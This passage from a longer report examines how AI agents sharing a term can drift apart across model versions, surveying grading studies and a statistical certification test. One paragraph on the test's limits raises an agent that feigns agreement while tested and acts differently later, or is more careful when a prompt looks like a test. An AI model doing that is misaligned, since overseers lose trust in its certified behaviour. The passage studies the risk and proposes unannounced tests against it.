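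Agents can also start using different definitions without any change of model. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes an industrial analytics platform with no mechanism to keep its agents on the same version of a factory's definitions. One agent could use version 1 of the list of machine stations while another used version 2. Chethan saw this while checking the platform and did not measure how often it caused errors.

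Agents can also agree with each other but differ from everyone else. If both models stay the same while people's usage changes, the agents may still agree on every case, giving a contradiction rate of 0, but both will be out of date. Two agents trained before the German eviction rule changed could agree that a tenant's emailed objection is invalid, and comparing their answers would not reveal the mistake.

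### What the laws predict for particular terms

The laws might help with this last gap, since it grows only as fast as human usage changes. The table applies the laws to three kinds of term. "Escrow" is money that a third party holds until a deal is complete, and "prompt injection" is an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system reads.

| Term | Type | Law of conformity | Law of innovation | If the control test is right |
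|---|---|---|---|---|
| "escrow" | rare, one main sense | changes faster | changes more slowly | perhaps slightly faster than "safe" |
| "safe" | common, many senses | changes more slowly | changes faster | perhaps slightly slower than "escrow" |
| "prompt injection" | new, one sense so far | outside the data | outside the data | no prediction |

The two laws make opposite predictions about whether "escrow" or "safe" is more stable. Suppose that "safe" is 100 times as common as "escrow" and that its neighbouring words are half as connected to each other. With Hamilton and colleagues' revised coefficients, the difference in frequency should make "safe" more stable by 1.4 to 5.7 standard deviations, while the difference in contexts should make it less stable by only 0.06 to 0.37 standard deviations. Even with the weakest frequency effect and the strongest polysemy effect, the neighbours of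 "safe" would have to be about a fourteenth as connected as those of "escrow" for the two effects to cancel out. If we take the laws at face value, "safe" is the better choice.

But most of the pattern also appeared in shuffled text. By Dubossarsky's estimate, "safe" keeps only a small advantage, spread over a decade. A company whose agreement lasts a year or two could ignore it.

The laws don't cover "prompt injection", because Hamilton and colleagues studied only words that were already established. Models usually fail to define words coined after their cutoffs, which is better evidence about new terms. An instruction that uses a new technical term should therefore define it.

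Having many senses matters to agents in a way that doesn't depend on time. Whenever "safe" appears, an agent has to work out which sense applies, and two agents may choose differently. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) compares how well current models and human reviewers make such choices, using a measure called kappa, which removes the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

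When the dictionary's senses were merged into broad groups, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 each had a kappa of about 0.81 with the reviewers (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). The reviewers agreed with each other roughly as well. When the fine senses were kept separate, the tested model's kappa was 0.549, compared with 0.600 among the reviewers. On hard examples, accuracy was about 65% for fine senses and 87–89% for broad ones.

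Agents will therefore rarely confuse a bank's safe with a safe investment. They are more likely to disagree about whether a "safe" post is one that won't cause harm or one that won't offend anybody.

### Displacement is not disagreement

Semantic displacement measures how far a word's contexts have moved, but two agents that share a term need to check whether they apply it to the same cases. A word's contexts and the cases it is applied to can change independently, as an invented example shows.

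Say a company has 200 cases, of which 180 are clear and 20 are borderline. The old version of its agent calls 50 of the clear cases and 10 of the borderline ones high-risk. The new version makes the same decisions, except that it also calls 6 of the other borderline cases high-risk, which brings the borderline total to 16. Both versions decide every case, so the contradiction rate is 6/200, or 3%.

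To measure displacement, suppose that every clear high-risk case mentions "fraud" and every borderline one mentions "overdue". If we count only the cases to which the agent applies the term, the vector for "high-risk" is (50, 10) for the old version and (50, 16) for the new one:

cosine = (50 × 50 + 10 × 16) / (√2,600 × √2,756) ≈ 0.994

The distance is about 0.006, so the term's average context has hardly moved, even though six decisions changed. In the earlier example of a bank whose fraud team wrote more reports, the distance was 0.22 although nobody had changed what they meant by "high-risk". The size of the distance therefore doesn't show whether the agents still agree on a term.

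The changed decisions are concentrated in the borderline cases, which the average doesn't show. Kappa between the two versions is 0.93 over all 200 cases but only 0.4 over the 20 borderline ones, where the new version has changed its answer 30% of the time. The company needs an agreed term mostly for these cases, because people can settle the clear ones without much help.

But 3% may be noise. *A Calibrated Instrument* also cites work by Chen, Zaharia and Zou on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023, in which the same version gave different answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions. Before attributing the difference to the new model, the company would have to run the old one twice on the same cases.

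Measures of change inside a model are not much better at finding the affected answers. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) covers coding problems that an old version got right and a new version gets wrong. No signal predicted these failures reliably, and changes in the model's internal representations often did little better than guessing. Changes in the probability a model gave to an answer helped predict these failures between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 but were nearly useless between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

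### Successive versions of one model

Few experiments closely resemble the agents' situation. The best evidence comes from studies in which successive versions of a model judge the same cases, mostly by giving them marks. A mark with a pass line works much like a vague term, since everything above the line counts as "acceptable".

Guo gave 20 models papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in November 2026, together with the official review form. Ratings run from 1 to 4, and a 3 or 4 favours acceptance. These are the shares of about 24 papers that each version of Claude Opus rated 3 or 4:

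| Version | Share rated 3 or 4 |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 82% |
| Opus 4.7 | 46% |
| Opus 4.8 | 54% |
| Opus 5 | 17% |
| Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 12% |

Human reviewers favoured acceptance in 31% of their reviews of these papers. On a further 57 papers, Opus 5.5 rejected 25 that Opus 4.6 favoured and favoured none that Opus 4.6 rejected. If "acceptable" had been an agreed term, the contradiction rate would have been 44%. Noise can't explain this, because when Guo reran each version on the original papers, the verdict changed on only one paper for each.

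The two versions ranked the 57 papers in a fairly similar order, with a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 for two runs of the same version. Much of the change was therefore in how good a paper had to be. Guo tried to fix the standard by telling the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted and that they should rate accordingly. Opus 5.5 stayed at 12% and Opus 4.6 rose to 92%, so the gap widened.

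The versions also found different things in the same papers. After Guo rewrote the criticisms in neutral language, Opus 5.5's contained a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and Opus 4.6's contained 12. When another model rated the original criticisms without knowing the scores, it favoured 35–38% of the papers based on Opus 4.6's text and 1% based on Opus 5.5's. An agent could thus change its verdicts because it has become better at finding problems, even if it understands "acceptable" as before. The other agent would face the same contradictions whether or not that understanding had changed.

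This is probably close to a worst case. The 20 models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of their 475 reviews, so nearly every paper was next to the line and a small change in strictness moved many of them across it. Five of the 11 steps from one generation to the next changed the share by 12 points or less, and OpenAI's models all stayed between 0% and 29%. Replacing the usual system prompt with a one-line prompt also lowered Opus 4.6's share from 82% to 57%, but left all 24 of Opus 5.5's ratings unchanged.

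Sunkavalli found smaller but more consistent shifts in the essay grades. Strictness changed by more than chance would produce in all five comparisons, four between successive versions in one family and one between Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. The largest change was 133 points on a scale of 1,000. All 12 models had similar correlations with the human marks, from 0.47 to 0.56, yet the strictest and the most lenient were 219 points apart. Correlation doesn't measure how harsh a grader is, but harshness can change who passes when the pass mark is fixed.

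Other work suggests that many updates change little. According to *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026), old and new machine learning models agree on 80% to 99.9% of inputs under realistic updates. *Auditing a Moving Target* also mentions a 2025 study that tested GPT-3.5 for 18 biases in management decisions and found its responses largely consistent between an early and a late version. Most inputs in ordinary use are probably clear cases, whereas the models themselves rated nearly all of Guo's as borderline.

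### Different models and the same vague term

Experiments that compare different models are relevant when two agents start out with different models, or when a company replaces its model with a competitor's. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) gave Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 the same written definition of a "decidable" rule, which is one that a fixed program could check, and had them label rules using it. A requirement to keep logs for 24 months is decidable, but a requirement that a disclosure be "adequate" isn't.

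Kappa between the models was 0.92 to 0.99 on obvious examples, but 0.20 to 0.50 on 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and from the guidance of FINRA, which regulates American brokers. GPT-4o labelled 41 of these conditions decidable and Llama labelled 145, including all but 2 of GPT-4o's, so they disagreed on 108 (47%). On 73 rules for a working AI agent, GPT-4o labelled more decidable than Llama did, 62 against 48, and they disagreed on 16. A company that knew GPT-4o applied the term more narrowly than Llama to regulations would have been wrong to expect the same for the agent's rules.

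Rhodes then gave the models a longer definition with a decision procedure and worked examples. Kappa on the regulations rose to between 0.55 and 0.69, but the labels did not become more accurate. Agents that only needed to agree would still benefit from the longer definition. The accuracy figures are the weaker part of the study, because another language model supplied the reference answers.

The experiment also shows how agreement can hide a shared error. When all four models classified a condition in the regulations as decidable, they were right 97% of the time, but this fell to 83% for the working agent's rules. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 both date from 2024, but a newer reasoning model that Rhodes tested later was even more likely to classify undecidable rules as decidable.

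Models with the same cutoff can also differ. Schoenegger and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion weights, on 150 content moderation examples each, giving each copy a different mix of labels. Across six terms, the copies contradicted each other 5.3% of the time, with no contradictions over "benign" and 2% over "sensitive". This shows that a few hundred examples can make two copies of a model disagree, but not how much two agents would normally disagree, because the team chose the labels to differ.

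Choosing two models from one developer may not help them apply an agreed term the same way. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested models on written rules for judging Korean customer support conversations. With the rules in English, average agreement between two models (kappa) was 0.745, whether they came from the same provider or different ones. With the rules in Korean, it was 0.697 for models from the same provider and 0.687 for models from different providers. The wording of a rule mattered more, since turning an affirmative rule into a negative one changed a model's verdict in 12% to 14% of cases.

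How much models agree on content moderation depends heavily on the test. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, gave seven systems the same hateful sentences without defining hate speech. For sentences about "woke people", the average score ranged from 0.417 to 0.943 on a scale from 0 to 1. The systems scale their scores differently, so a gap between two scores doesn't always mean that one system would remove a post and the other keep it. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), the models applied the written policy of the social network Bluesky and usually agreed on the label. When two of them disagreed, they tended to cite different rules. The second test used newer models as well as a written policy, so we can't tell which of these made the labels more alike.

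Agreement also varies with the term. In *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics* (2026), five models labelled lyrics for four psychological themes. Kappa across the models was about 0.61 for self-esteem but 0.42 for seeking recognition. Each model's repeated labels agreed better with one another than with the other models' labels.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT versions from 4o to 5.5, to turn 11 expressions of probability into numbers from 0 to 100. On average the models put the expressions in the same order as people, and they barely differed over "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They differed most over "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. People also disagreed with each other about it, some putting it near zero and others near 50.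 An instruction to report every "possible" fraud would therefore be risky even if no one replaced a model. When the researchers asked for explanations, each model's answers became steadier, but the models differed more from each other.

Words that agents act on can be even less predictable. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to raise the share of working time spent on a task "slightly", "significantly" or by one of eight similar words. When the share started at 0% or 5%, weak and strong words typically led to results about 40 percentage points apart, but when it started at 75%, all ten words typically led to 80%. Two agents that agreed about "slightly" in one situation might therefore disagree about it in another. Tabach did not compare models, so how often this happens is unknown.

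### Slow drift and sudden replacement

Research on semantic change suggests that most terms probably drift too slowly to matter during an agreement. At the rate Eger and Mehler found for American English, a word's similarity to its own earlier use falls by less than 0.001 over two years. Most of the English words that Herman and Rychlý's program flagged over a period of that length were not worth a lexicographer's attention. The exceptions are terms tied to events or rules, because a pandemic or an amended law can change which cases a term should cover within weeks.

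By contrast, studies of model versions suggest that replacing a model can change an agent's verdicts the same day. The share of verdicts that change ranges from a fraction of a percent to 79%, depending on the model and the cases. The 79% is the share of papers on which the two Opus versions disagreed when Guo told them the acceptance rate. The highest estimates come from a few recent preprints about grading, and none of the researchers tracked a term agreed between two working agents through a real replacement. They also didn't sort terms by frequency, so nobody knows whether models disagree more about rare terms than common ones.

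For a company, the number of borderline cases is likely to matter more than the age or frequency of the word. If a new version changes only borderline verdicts,

contradiction rate = share of cases that are borderline × share of those that flip

In the invented example, the rate is 10% × 30%, or 3%. If half the cases were borderline, the same update would give a rate of 15%. That share isn't extreme for legal material, since Rhodes's four models disagreed on 61% of the conditions taken from regulations.

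## Testing whether agents still share a term

A company can measure how often two agents contradict each other over a term before letting them rely on it. In February 2026, Schoenegger and colleagues proposed a procedure for this called certification. It uses only the agents' answers, so it works even if the company can't see inside the models.

### From verdicts to a certified term

The procedure has five steps:

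1. The testers choose a sample of cases, such as loan applications, and give each one a public identifier so that everybody refers to the same case.
2. They ask both agents whether the term applies to each case. An agent can assent, dissent or stay neutral, and a program writes every verdict to a ledger, a shared record that nobody can alter afterwards.
3. They count k, the number of cases on which both agents assented or dissented, and c, the number of those on which one assented and the other dissented. The observed contradiction rate is c/k.
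4. They calculate an upper limit for the true contradiction rate, since a small sample may understate it.
5. They certify the term if this limit is no higher than a threshold, τ, and if the agents both reached a decision on a large enough share of the cases.

The agents may then use only certified terms for decisions on which they must agree, but can still use other words in exchanges where little is at stake. An auditor with access to the ledger can repeat the calculation and trace each contradiction to a particular case.

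The idea goes back to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who in 1960 imagined a linguist learning an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a local speaker says "gavagai". The linguist then asks "Gavagai?" in other situations and notes when the speaker agrees, disagrees or does neither. Quine defined the stimulus meaning of a sentence as the stimulations that would prompt a yes together with those that would prompt a no. Schoenegger and colleagues apply this to single terms, with cases as the stimulations.

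A verdict also depends on what the speaker knows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine*, someone who knows that an apparent rabbit is a fake won't agree to "rabbit", but someone who doesn't know will. Similarly, an agent that can see a customer's payment history may call a loan high-risk when an agent without it does not, even if both use the term in the same way. Testers can remove this difference by giving both agents the same file, but it may return when the agents start work.

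### How many cases a test needs

For the upper limit, Schoenegger and colleagues use a formula called the Wilson bound:

u = [ p̂ + z²/(2k) + z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/k + z²/(4k²) ) ] / ( 1 + z²/k )

Here p̂ is the observed contradiction rate, c/k, and z depends on how much confidence the testers want. For 95% confidence it is 1.645. If the agents never contradict each other, p̂ is 0 and the formula shrinks to

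u = z² / (k + z²) ≈ 2.71 / (k + 2.71)

A term with no contradictions needs 52 shared verdicts to pass at a 5% threshold, because the limit is 5.04% with 51 verdicts and 4.95% with 52. A term with one contradiction needs 87.

| Contradictions found | Shared verdicts needed, 10% threshold | 5% threshold | 2% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 52 | 133 |
| 1 | 42 | 87 | 222 |
| 2 | 58 | 118 | 300 |
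| 3 | 72 | 147 | 373 |

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest thresholds of about 2–5% where safety is critical and 10–20% for exploratory work.

The simplest textbook interval would not work here because the margin it adds to the observed rate, z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/k), is 0 when the agents haven't contradicted each other. A term would then pass after one case. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper on testing agents that operate computers, recommends the Wilson formula for the same reason.

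The guarantee is slightly weaker than Schoenegger and colleagues state. If a term's true contradiction rate is exactly 5%, the chance of seeing no contradictions in 52 cases is 0.95⁵², or 6.9%, which is more than the 5% the procedure is supposed to allow. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, puts the upper limit on the rate at about 3/k when k cases produce no contradictions. *Mathematical properties and finite-population correction for the Wilson score interval* (2021) compares this limit with Wilson's and prefers Wilson's because it also works for fewer than three cases. At a 5% threshold, though, the rule of three requires 60 cases, which would keep the chance of a wrong pass below 5%.

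The 95% also isn't the share of certified terms that are sound, which depends partly on how good the terms were to begin with. If a company tested 100 terms on 52 cases each, and their true rates were all just above 5%, about seven would pass despite being over the threshold.

### When an agent stays neutral

An agent could avoid contradictions by staying neutral on every hard case. To limit this, the procedure also calculates

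coverage = k / (cases on which at least one agent assented or dissented)

and rejects the term if coverage is below a chosen floor, which was 10% in the simulations. Say one agent decides all of 600 cases and the other decides only the 52 clearest, with no contradictions. The Wilson limit is low enough, but coverage is 52/600, or 8.7%, so the term fails. With 500 cases instead of 600, coverage would be 10.4% and the term would pass.

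A floor of 10% is very permissive for an instruction like "flag high-risk cases". If the agent that sets the policy assents and the agent that does the flagging stays neutral, the case probably goes unflagged, but the procedure doesn't count the mismatch as a contradiction. A company that cares about missed cases would need to set a much higher floor or count these mismatches as failures.

### Results

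Schoenegger and colleagues first tried the procedure on two simulated agents with six colour terms. Each run used 400 cases for certification and 600 to measure how often the agents disagreed afterwards. The program turned 5% of verdicts neutral and reversed 1% of the rest to imitate the randomness of real models. The threshold was 5%.

| Agents | Disagreement, all terms | Disagreement, certified terms only | Terms certified, of six |
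|---|---|---|---|
| Same policy | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| Moderate drift | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| Unrelated policies | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

Two agents with the same policy will contradict each other about 2% of the time if each reverses 1% of its verdicts, so certification removed nearly all the disagreement that wasn't noise. But it also rejected more than a third of the terms when the agents' policies were identical. A term with a 2% contradiction rate needs at least 118 shared verdicts to have an even chance of passing, and the team tested each term on only some of the 400 cases.

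The bottom row is less impressive than it looks because no term passed in 95 of 100 runs, which left the agents no shared vocabulary in which to disagree. The abstract's claim of a reduction of up to 96% comes from this row.

The team also tried the procedure on their two fine-tuned content moderation models. They used 120 invented posts for certification, with a threshold of 6%, and 50 others to measure the effect. Only "benign" and "sensitive" passed, and disagreement fell from 5.3% over all six terms to 2.6% over those two. Fifty posts and two terms give at most 100 comparisons, so if the 2.6% pools the verdicts on both terms, it represents one or two contradictions. The upper Wilson limit is then above 7%, so the test can't rule out that disagreement stayed the same.

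The terms that failed were "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate". Moderators could hardly work without them, and an agent that is not allowed to rely on "escalate" has no agreed way to pass a difficult post to someone else.

### After a term has drifted

Passing the test shows only that the two agents shared the term when they were tested. In another simulation, Schoenegger and colleagues changed how one agent used a term after the tenth of 50 rounds. When they did not update the certified vocabulary, disagreement over it rose from 2.2% to 4.6%.

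That average is still under the 5% threshold, although one term had drifted badly. The vocabulary held about 4.4 terms on average. If the agents used them equally often and the others stayed at 2.2%, the drifted term's rate must have been about 13%. A company that checked only the overall rate would have missed the drift.

Their remedy is recertification. The testers periodically repeat the procedure for each term, using recent cases, and withdraw any term that fails. In the simulation, this brought disagreement back to about 2% and cut the vocabulary from 4.4 terms to 3.5.

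Frequent tests with small samples would also remove good terms. A term whose true contradiction rate is 1% has a 59% chance of getting through 52 cases without a contradiction. If a company repeated the test every month, the term would have about a 0.2% chance of passing all twelve times in a year. Larger samples avoid this but cost more.

Schoenegger and colleagues also sketch a procedure called renegotiation for restoring withdrawn terms. The agent that has given more yes-or-no verdicts on the term counts as the more "entrenched", and the other agent adopts its interpretation. Both then take the test again on new cases. In the simulation, the vocabulary recovered to 4.0 terms.

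When a company replaces one of two agents, this rule would usually favour the agent that stayed, because it has had longer to build up verdicts. But the rule also favours models that seldom decline to answer. On news from after their training data ended, GPT-OSS-120B usually answered and Claude Sonnet 4 usually declined, so the rule would make GPT-OSS-120B the authority, although Pęzik's team found most of its answers wrong.

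A model may also be unable to adopt another model's interpretation when asked. When Guo told two versions of Claude Opus what share of papers to accept, the gap between them widened. The repeated test is therefore the more important part of renegotiation.

### Limits of certification

The procedure certifies words one at a time. Two agents might pass the tests for "high" and "risk" and still disagree about "high-risk", so the company has to test the whole phrase. "Sensitive" means one thing in a medical file and another in a political post, so testing the agents on medical files does not show whether they agree on political posts.

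The guarantee also covers each term separately. If a decision depends on ten certified terms, each with a 5% contradiction rate, and the contradictions are independent, the agents would differ on at least one term in about 40% of such decisions (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

The procedure compares two agents at a time, so the number of comparisons grows quickly as agents are added. Ten agents require 45 comparisons. Testing nine of them against the tenth would take only nine, but two agents that each contradict the tenth on 5% of cases may contradict each other on as many as 10%.

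The most serious assumption is that agents answer honestly. An agent could agree during the test and apply the term differently afterwards. Schoenegger and colleagues thought in February 2026 that this was probably beyond current systems, because the agent would have to recognise the test, see what it could gain, and keep up the pretence. They suggest unannounced tests and secret cases for more capable agents. Even without intending to deceive, an agent that is more careful when a prompt looks like a test will have a higher contradiction rate at work than the certificate implies.

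Agents may also load different definitions after passing the test. Chethan found agents on an industrial platform using different versions of the factory's definitions, and they could also call the same place "S1", "CNC-Bay-1" or "North Machining Area". Certification would miss such a mismatch unless the agents took the test with the definitions and tools they use at work.

### Drift in a community of agents

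Researchers can also look for drift in what agents write to each other. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (October 2026) looks for it in eight weeks of posts on MoltBook, a social network for AI agents with more than 170,000 registered agents. Agents there coin words. "Crustafarian", meaning a follower of a religion that agents founded on the site, spread to more than 500 agents in over 80 subforums.

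The team wanted to know whether word meanings settle among AI agents as they do among people. For each site, they trained word2vec on all the posts together, then continued the training separately for each week. Because each week's training started from the same vectors, the results needed no rotation to align them. They compared MoltBook with Reddit in eight-week windows, and with 19 years of the Taiwanese forum PTT in monthly steps.

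One of the three measures is semantic displacement between consecutive periods, averaged over the vocabulary. Another is neighbourhood stability, which compares a word's 25 nearest neighbours in the two periods. It is the number of words that appear in both lists divided by the number of distinct words across the two lists. If the lists share 10 words, the stability is 10/40, or 0.25.

The remaining measure, lag-1 autocorrelation, is the correlation between how far a word moves in one period and how far it moves in the next. It is 1 for a word that moves 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in successive periods, and −1 for a word that moves 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3. The team calculated it for the 200 words that moved the most on each site, and took a high value as a sign that a community's past usage limits how its words can change.

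| Measure | MoltBook | Reddit | PTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement per period | 0.226 | 0.120 | 0.111 |
| Neighbourhood stability | 0.268 | 0.384 | 0.332 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.167 | 0.313 | 0.622 |
| Displacement in shuffled data | 0.101 | not reported | 0.017 |

Words on MoltBook moved almost twice as far in a week as words on Reddit. Both sites are mainly in English, so language can't explain the gap, and subject matter doesn't seem to either. Displacement ranged from 0.172 to 0.235 within MoltBook's 20 subforums, compared with 0.055 to 0.100 in eight Reddit forums, four of them chosen to match MoltBook's topics.

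Part of the gap is noise. The researchers describe their control as shuffling the order of the weeks, but that alone would hardly reduce the distances, so the program presumably mixed text between weeks. Shuffled MoltBook data gave a displacement of 0.101, about 45% of the real figure, compared with 15% on PTT. Subtracting the noise leaves 0.125 for MoltBook and 0.095 for PTT, so MoltBook's words moved about 1.3 times as far as PTT's, down from twice as far before the correction. The main comparison can't be corrected in the same way because there is no shuffled figure for Reddit.

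The researchers also used XL-LEXEME, which compares individual occurrences of a word, on the 500 words that moved the most on each site. MoltBook again scored highest, but only slightly, at 0.093 compared with 0.081 for Reddit. Word use on MoltBook probably does shift more from week to week, but how much more depends heavily on the method.

The autocorrelation result is weaker still. Eight weeks give only seven distances per word, and so six pairs of successive movements. MoltBook's autocorrelation of 0.167 is not significantly different from that of the same distances in random order. When the team cut a longer Reddit series into eight-week stretches, the average fell to 0.021, below MoltBook's value. They take the small overlap between the two ranges as evidence of a real difference, but their argument needs a difference in the opposite direction.

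MoltBook was only eight weeks old when it was studied, and people on a new forum may not have settled usage either. The researchers therefore tested the first eight weeks of r/vibecoding, a Reddit forum founded in 2025. Its autocorrelation was 0.082, about half of MoltBook's, but it was statistically significant and MoltBook's was not. This is weak evidence that AI agents settle on meanings less well than people do. The researchers accept that only a study over several years could rule out the effect of a forum's age.

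### Why usage can move when the models don't

The researchers suggest that word use on MoltBook shifts because nothing an agent reads there changes its weights, so a convention that agents reach in one thread doesn't carry over to the next unless someone shows it to them again. People's memory of earlier conventions limits how far their usage strays.

A change in who posts can also move the average. Suppose agents on one model use "shard" for part of a database and agents on another use it for part of a blockchain. One week the first group writes 80 posts with the word and the second writes 20, and the next week each writes 50. Counting the two kinds of context gives the vectors (80, 20) and (50, 50), which are 0.14 apart. That is more than Reddit's weekly average, though no agent has changed how it uses the word.

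Discussion with other agents can change what an agent writes. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, assigned agents a side on a disputed policy. In the five models they tested without other agents' input, every agent kept its side for 20 rounds. In discussion, GPT-4.1 agents stayed in separate camps, Claude Sonnet 5 agents partly did, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 agents abandoned their camps. The experiment concerned opinions, not word meanings, but an agent that gives up its opinion in discussion might also give up its reading of "high-risk". So two agents that pass a test on separate case files could still come to read the term differently after a long exchange with other agents.

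Some agents on MoltBook may also have changed models, since operators can move an agent to a new model at any time. The researchers could identify the model family for only 35% of the agents whose introductions they read.

### What the methods would find for "high-risk"

Certification and displacement respond to different events. The table applies both methods to the company with two agents.

| Event | Contradictions on shared cases | Displacement in the agents' messages |
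|---|---|---|
| The agents start out on models of different ages | visible before they begin work | visible only once both have written a lot |
| A replacement flags more borderline cases | visible if the test includes such cases | almost none |
| The fraud team writes more reports | none | large |
| Both agents keep a meaning that people have dropped | none | none |

In the earlier invented example, the new version of an agent changed 6 verdicts out of 200. The observed contradiction rate is 3%, but the Wilson limit is 5.7%, so "high-risk" would fail at a 5% threshold. The term would have passed with four contradictions. If the company had tested only the 180 clear cases, it would have found no contradictions and a limit of 1.5%. On the 20 borderline cases alone, the limit is 48%. The result depends on which cases the testers choose, so a company that wants to know about borderline cases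 has to include plenty of them.

The company should test a new model before switching to it, and repeat the test at intervals in case a provider updates a model without announcing it.

To find out whether both agents have fallen behind human usage, the company would have to ask people to judge recent cases and compare their verdicts with the agents'. If the agents agree with each other but disagree with people on more cases than they did a year ago, either circumstances have changed or people have become stricter about applying the term.

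### Frequency and the cost of testing

Word frequency is a poor predictor of how fast an agent's use of a term will change, but it does affect how long a test takes. Suppose a company handles 100 cases a day and a term comes up in one case out of 200. Collecting 52 cases in which both agents give a verdict would take 104 days, and the provider may have replaced one of the models by then. A term that comes up in every case would need less than a day. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that rare terms may fail for lack of data even if the agents agree about them.

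Testers can invent cases for rare terms, as Schoenegger's team did for its content moderation test, but invented cases may be clearer than real ones. Testers also have to decide whether an agent should dissent or stay neutral when a term is irrelevant to a case. Suppose 5 of 1,000 transactions might involve terrorist financing, and one agent assents and the other dissents on each of the 5. If both dissent on the other 995, the contradiction rate is 0.5% and the Wilson limit is 1.0%. The term would pass at any of the suggested thresholds, although the agents disagreed about every transaction that either flagged.

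To prevent this, the testers could count only the cases to which at least one agent applies the term. The contradiction rate here would then be 100%. But they would need 52 such cases for a pass, and at 5 in every 1,000 transactions, they would have to check more than 10,000 transactions to find them.
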